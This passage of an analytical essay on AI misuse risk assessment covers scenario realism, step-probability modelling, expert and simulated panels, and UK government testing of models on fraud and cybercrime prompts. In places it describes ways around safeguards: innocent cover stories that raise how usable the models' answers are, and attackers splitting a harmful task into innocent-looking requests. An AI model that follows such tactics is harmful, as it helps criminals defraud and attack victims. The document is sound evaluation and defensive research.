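Performance depends on quality, reliability, cost and ease of use, compared with whatever the attacker would use otherwise. Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 exercise in which students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. Policymakers took notice, but the exercise did not compare the chatbot with a search engine, so it gave little evidence of whether an attacker would gain anything. Later studies that made such comparisons had less clear-cut results.

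Experiments can come close to a real misuse. Kreps and Kriner sent 7,132 American state legislators letters written by people or by AI, to see whether someone could use AI to fake public opinion. Legislators replied to the AI letters only a few per cent less often. This is good evidence that the method would work, but it can't show that propagandists would adopt it. Goldstein and Sastry point out that to test this, researchers would have to give the system to propagandists, which would be unethical.

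Observed use is the most direct evidence, and it often shows that a scenario needs correcting. Investigators can look at what people used the system for, who they were and how often they did it. Goldstein and Sastry imagine a developer that expects terrorists to ask a model about chemical weapons and finds them using it to plan the timing and logistics of an attack. They also give a real example from the 1980s, when American government analysts feared that publishing the source code for encryption would let the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities. One cause of such mistakes is mirroring, in which analysts assume that adversaries will misuse a system the same way the analysts would. Developer staff are probably prone to it when they write about an attacker they have never met.

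Before a release, staff have only the first two stages, plus their own judgement of how likely the story is.

### Why detail misleads

That judgement suffers from a conflict built into scenario writing. A tester needs a detailed scenario, but every added detail makes it less likely that events will unfold exactly as written. Suppose the investment fraud has five steps, and each succeeds with probability 0.8 if the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that all five succeed is:

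0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

Most people would call each step likely, yet the whole fraud fails two times out of three. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often rate a detailed story as more likely than a general one that includes it. The story of Dana, with her debts, her cousin and her list of 600 old customers, can't be more probable than "someone uses the assistant for fraud", though it may seem so, because Dana's fraud would be one instance of that.

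Multiplying the probabilities of the steps avoids that mistake but introduces others. Small errors grow quickly. In a five-step scenario, a probability of 0.7 for each step gives 0.17 overall, and 0.9 gives 0.59, so two colleagues who differ slightly about each step can differ more than threefold about the scenario.

The phrase "if the earlier ones have succeeded" is also essential. If 80% of fraudsters succeeded at every step and the other 20% failed at every step, each step would have an 80% success rate, and so would the whole fraud, because anyone who got through the first step would get through the rest. A group that ignored the "if" and multiplied the steps' success rates together would get 33%.

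A harm can be likely even if one scenario leading to it is unlikely. If there are three independent routes to the same harm and each has a 33% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 70%. Staff should not drop investment fraud just because they have found a weak step in Dana's version of it.

### What police and policy specialists reviewed

People who investigate crimes can often tell whether a step is realistic without calculating anything. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) included this kind of review in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, a study at the UK government's AI Security Institute that covered romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Law enforcement specialists and policy officials attended workshops where they heard a briefing, looked at draft material, discussed its problems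 and ranked the changes they wanted.

| Stage | What the specialists reviewed | What they contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk modelling | The points in a crime where AI might help | Checks against their own experience, and modifications |
| Choice of scenarios | The range of attacks and victims | A judgement on whether these were priority threats |
| Attacker profiles | A lone criminal with few technical skills, a lone technical criminal and an organised group | Specific constraints for each profile |
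| Prompts | Whether the sequence of requests followed a real crime | Changes to make the requests more realistic |
| Scoring rules | Whether the scores captured what concerned investigators | Examples for each level |
| Calibration | Answers from models | Scores to compare with automatic marking |

Mai and colleagues describe the kinds of change but not the changes themselves, so readers can't tell whether the specialists adjusted a few details or threw out whole steps. The specific changes would indicate how wrong the researchers' first drafts were.

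The researchers then turned the scenarios into tests. They combined three crimes with three attacker profiles to make nine variants. They divided each crime into six stages, from planning to scaling up, and wrote an opening request and a follow-up for every stage. Each request had two versions, one openly criminal and the other with an innocent explanation, such as preparing a talk on security. This produced 9 × 6 × 2 × 2 = 216 prompts, which they used to test 14 models.

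Most responses were of little use to a criminal. On a six-point scale for how readily a criminal could use the material, 88.5% of responses scored one or two, meaning the model refused or offered only generic information. Only 5.6% scored four or more, the level at which the material was ready to use. For two models that other people had retrained to remove their safeguards, 22.5% did. The innocent versions of the requests raised scores by an average of 0.86 points.

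The attacker profile made almost no difference to the answers. This is consistent with the earlier point that uplift depends on the attacker, because the scores measure the model's output, not what a particular criminal could do with it.

These results don't show that the three scenarios are unrealistic. The prompts were fixed, so the researchers could not adapt to a refusal as a criminal would, and they tried only simple ways around the safeguards. The newest models they tested date from 2025. They tested whether models supplied information and materials, but not whether a model could run a scam itself for six weeks, which is the assistant's main role in the investment fraud scenario. They also relied on specialists' estimates of what an ordinary web search would find instead of comparing the models with one. On that scale, the human markers' agreement was 0.76, where 1 is perfect.

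Reviewing for realism can also remove too much. Mai and colleagues chose crimes that were already common, partly because the specialists considered them priorities, so they could not discover new ones. They based their model of fraud on an English offence that covers false statements. They left out other offences, including fraud by abuse of position, because they thought these centre on human interactions and are unlikely to benefit from AI. The widower's son, who controls his father's account, seems close to what they left out.

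### Probabilities for each step

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, quantified the risk of nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They chose the nine with help from four cybersecurity experts, favouring attacks that had been common in the past and removing unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.

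For each scenario they estimated the yearly harm:

Harm = number of attackers × attempts by each attacker in a year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage from each success

They calculated the chance of success by dividing the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining access to a network or avoiding detection. They estimated the probability that each tactic would succeed given that the previous one had, then multiplied the results. Where several techniques could each complete a step, they combined the techniques' probabilities as an OR branch. For two independent techniques with probabilities A and B, the chance that at least one works is A + B − A × B.

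They first used past incidents and published statistics to make these estimates for a world in which AI gave attackers no real help. To estimate the effect of AI, they linked each estimate to the hardest task a model could complete on one of two hacking benchmarks. For example, an expert would judge how likely a step was to succeed if the attacker's model could solve a particular puzzle but nothing harder.

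Human experts made estimates for only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, because the work was slow and few people had the knowledge. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. In a modified Delphi study, each made 50 estimates twice, with a discussion in between. Each estimate required a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, a level of confidence and a reason. The process takes weeks or months, and the nine scenarios together needed thousands of estimates.

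For the other eight, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They described five imaginary cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and had the model answer as each one. They prompted it to break the benchmark task into parts, judge their difficulty, make an initial estimate, consider the uncertainty and then give a final figure. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

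The researchers also ran the simulated panel on the ransomware scenario to compare it with the human panel. Its estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. Because these differences multiply, the human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated panel's. Agreement about the steps of an attack is therefore weak evidence of agreement about how much harm it would do.

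A second round did not improve the simulated panel's estimates, although it usually improves those of human panels. This is probably because all five experts were the same model, with the same knowledge, so they could learn little from one another's explanations. Murray and colleagues suspect that the personas were too alike, which would also explain why their estimates varied less than the humans' did. A developer that replaced its fraud investigators with five simulated ones would risk getting much the same opinion from all of them.

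*Scalable Delphi* (2026) gives more encouraging results for simulated panels, whose estimates had correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with the true results on three cybersecurity benchmarks. But correlation only measures whether higher estimates go with higher results, so a panel that always gave a third of the true figure would have a perfect correlation. This matters because the problem in the ransomware comparison was that the figures were too low. Benchmarks also have known answers, whereas nobody knows how many criminals will attempt an attack next year.

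Even some of the human estimates were odd. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of their estimate for attackers without it. Another gave the same estimate for every benchmark task, regardless of difficulty. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They published them so that specialists could pinpoint their disagreements, which is difficult when one person calls a scenario "likely" and another "far-fetched".

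A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online post about this kind of modelling, guesses that asking experts directly for the overall risk would give better estimates. This avoids multiplying small errors from each step, but experts may overrate a scenario because it is detailed, and a single estimate doesn't show which step they doubt. A developer could ask for both overall and step-by-step estimates and investigate any scenario where the two are far apart.

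### Old scenarios and later events

Estimates can be compared with one another immediately, but we have to wait to see whether attackers do what a scenario describes. The 2018 report from the Oxford workshop is old enough to check against what attackers have done since. Brundage and colleagues meant its scenarios as illustrations, and warned that some might never happen and that people would invent others. They considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, so the report covers the period up to early 2023.

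| Digital scenarios in the 2018 report | Misuse that companies have since reported |
|---|---|
| AI writes personalised messages that trick people into giving up information | Attackers use AI to write sophisticated phishing messages |
| AI picks out victims by their wealth and willingness to pay | Attackers use AI to profile victims |
| AI automates hacking, alone or together with people | Anthropic reports an espionage campaign in November 2025 |
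| No matching scenario | People use AI to get remote jobs under false identities |

The right-hand column comes from company reports that Mai and colleagues cite. Anthropic described the espionage campaign as the first reported one that AI had orchestrated. Mai and colleagues cite it as an example of attackers dividing a harmful task into requests that look innocent, which is why they tested innocent wording. The 2018 entry on automated hacking mentions better target selection, evasion of detection and responses to the target's behavior. It doesn't mention dividing up the task, which would have been the most useful part for a developer designing safeguards to know in advance.

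Three matches out of four are weak evidence of foresight. The entry on automated hacking doesn't name an attacker, an aim or a victim, so almost any serious attack that used AI would fit it. The campaign also came nearly three years after the five-year period ended. Counting it as a match means ignoring the deadline, and a scenario without a deadline can't be proved wrong. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that some of the misuses were already happening on a small scale in 2018, so predicting more of them was easy.

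The table also leaves out the scenarios that did not come true. These matter because a list of 200 scenarios of which ten came true would have more hits than a list of ten of which five came true, but would be a much worse guide to what to test. A fair comparison would have to check every scenario in the report, using more than reports about fraud and hacking. Those would not mention, for example, an attack like the one in a 2018 scenario, where a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a ministry and kills the finance minister, even if it had happened.

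Any assessment of realism should also count incidents that the scenarios did not anticipate, such as the remote jobs and the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in was outside the scope of the 2018 report, however, because Brundage and colleagues considered only deliberate misuse.

All these counts depend on which misuse is detected. Suppose 100 careless fraudsters and 100 careful ones use the assistant, and the abuse team catches 60 of the careless and five of the careful. Its records then contain 65 cases, 92% of them careless. If the developer's list describes only careless fraud, staff will conclude that they predicted almost all the fraud, although they predicted only half of it.

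Collecting more of the same data can make this bias worse. If better monitoring catches 90 careless fraudsters and still only five careful ones, the careless share of those caught rises to about 95%. Goldstein and Sastry report the same concern about databases of cyberattacks, where extra records may strengthen a bias if the hidden cases differ from the public ones. Journalists who interview criminals or read leaked messages can find some cases that monitoring misses, because they don't depend on the developer's alarms.

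### Checking scenarios that outsiders cannot read

Outside specialists could help a developer judge whether its scenarios are realistic, but publishing a full description of how to commit a serious crime could also help criminals. Meta publishes its outcomes and a short account of each threat scenario, but withholds the full steps, tasks and enabling capabilities while it works out how to balance transparency and security.

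This is a reasonable precaution, especially for biological weapons, but it prevents outsiders from checking the details that most need checking. Meta's fraud scenario mentions messages and the "grooming" of victims, but its two example capabilities concern payments and account management. Neither covers conversation, the first bottleneck in the running example. Meta publishes only examples, so it may well test for conversation too, but a fraud investigator can't tell from the framework. The investigator also can't tell how good a model must be at any of these tasks to count as high risk, because Meta gives no figure for fraud.

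Reviewers can still use public documents to judge whether each outcome meets Meta's own four criteria, and to compare the framework with the preparedness reports that Meta promises to publish when it releases frontier models. These reports are supposed to include test results and methods, the time and resources testers had, comparisons with human experts where available, and the reasons for any redactions. If a report contained no fraud-related test, reviewers would know that something was missing even without having seen the scenario. When Meta releases a model's weights, reviewers can also test the model themselves.

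Someone outside the company has to see the steps to check them. Mai and colleagues keep their prompts and detailed scoring rules private but offer them to verified researchers, and a developer could similarly share its steps with a few former fraud investigators. The investigators could report publicly how many steps they found unrealistic and whether each important step had a test, without describing the steps themselves. As a different compromise, Murray and colleagues published one complete model of a ransomware attack carried out without AI, with a probability for each broad tactic. Specialists can dispute the probabilities, but the model doesn't give criminals instructions.

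If a developer keeps a dated copy of its list to measure recall, it could also leave a sealed duplicate with an outside body. Reviewers who later counted the hits, misses and surprises would know that the developer had not revised the list.
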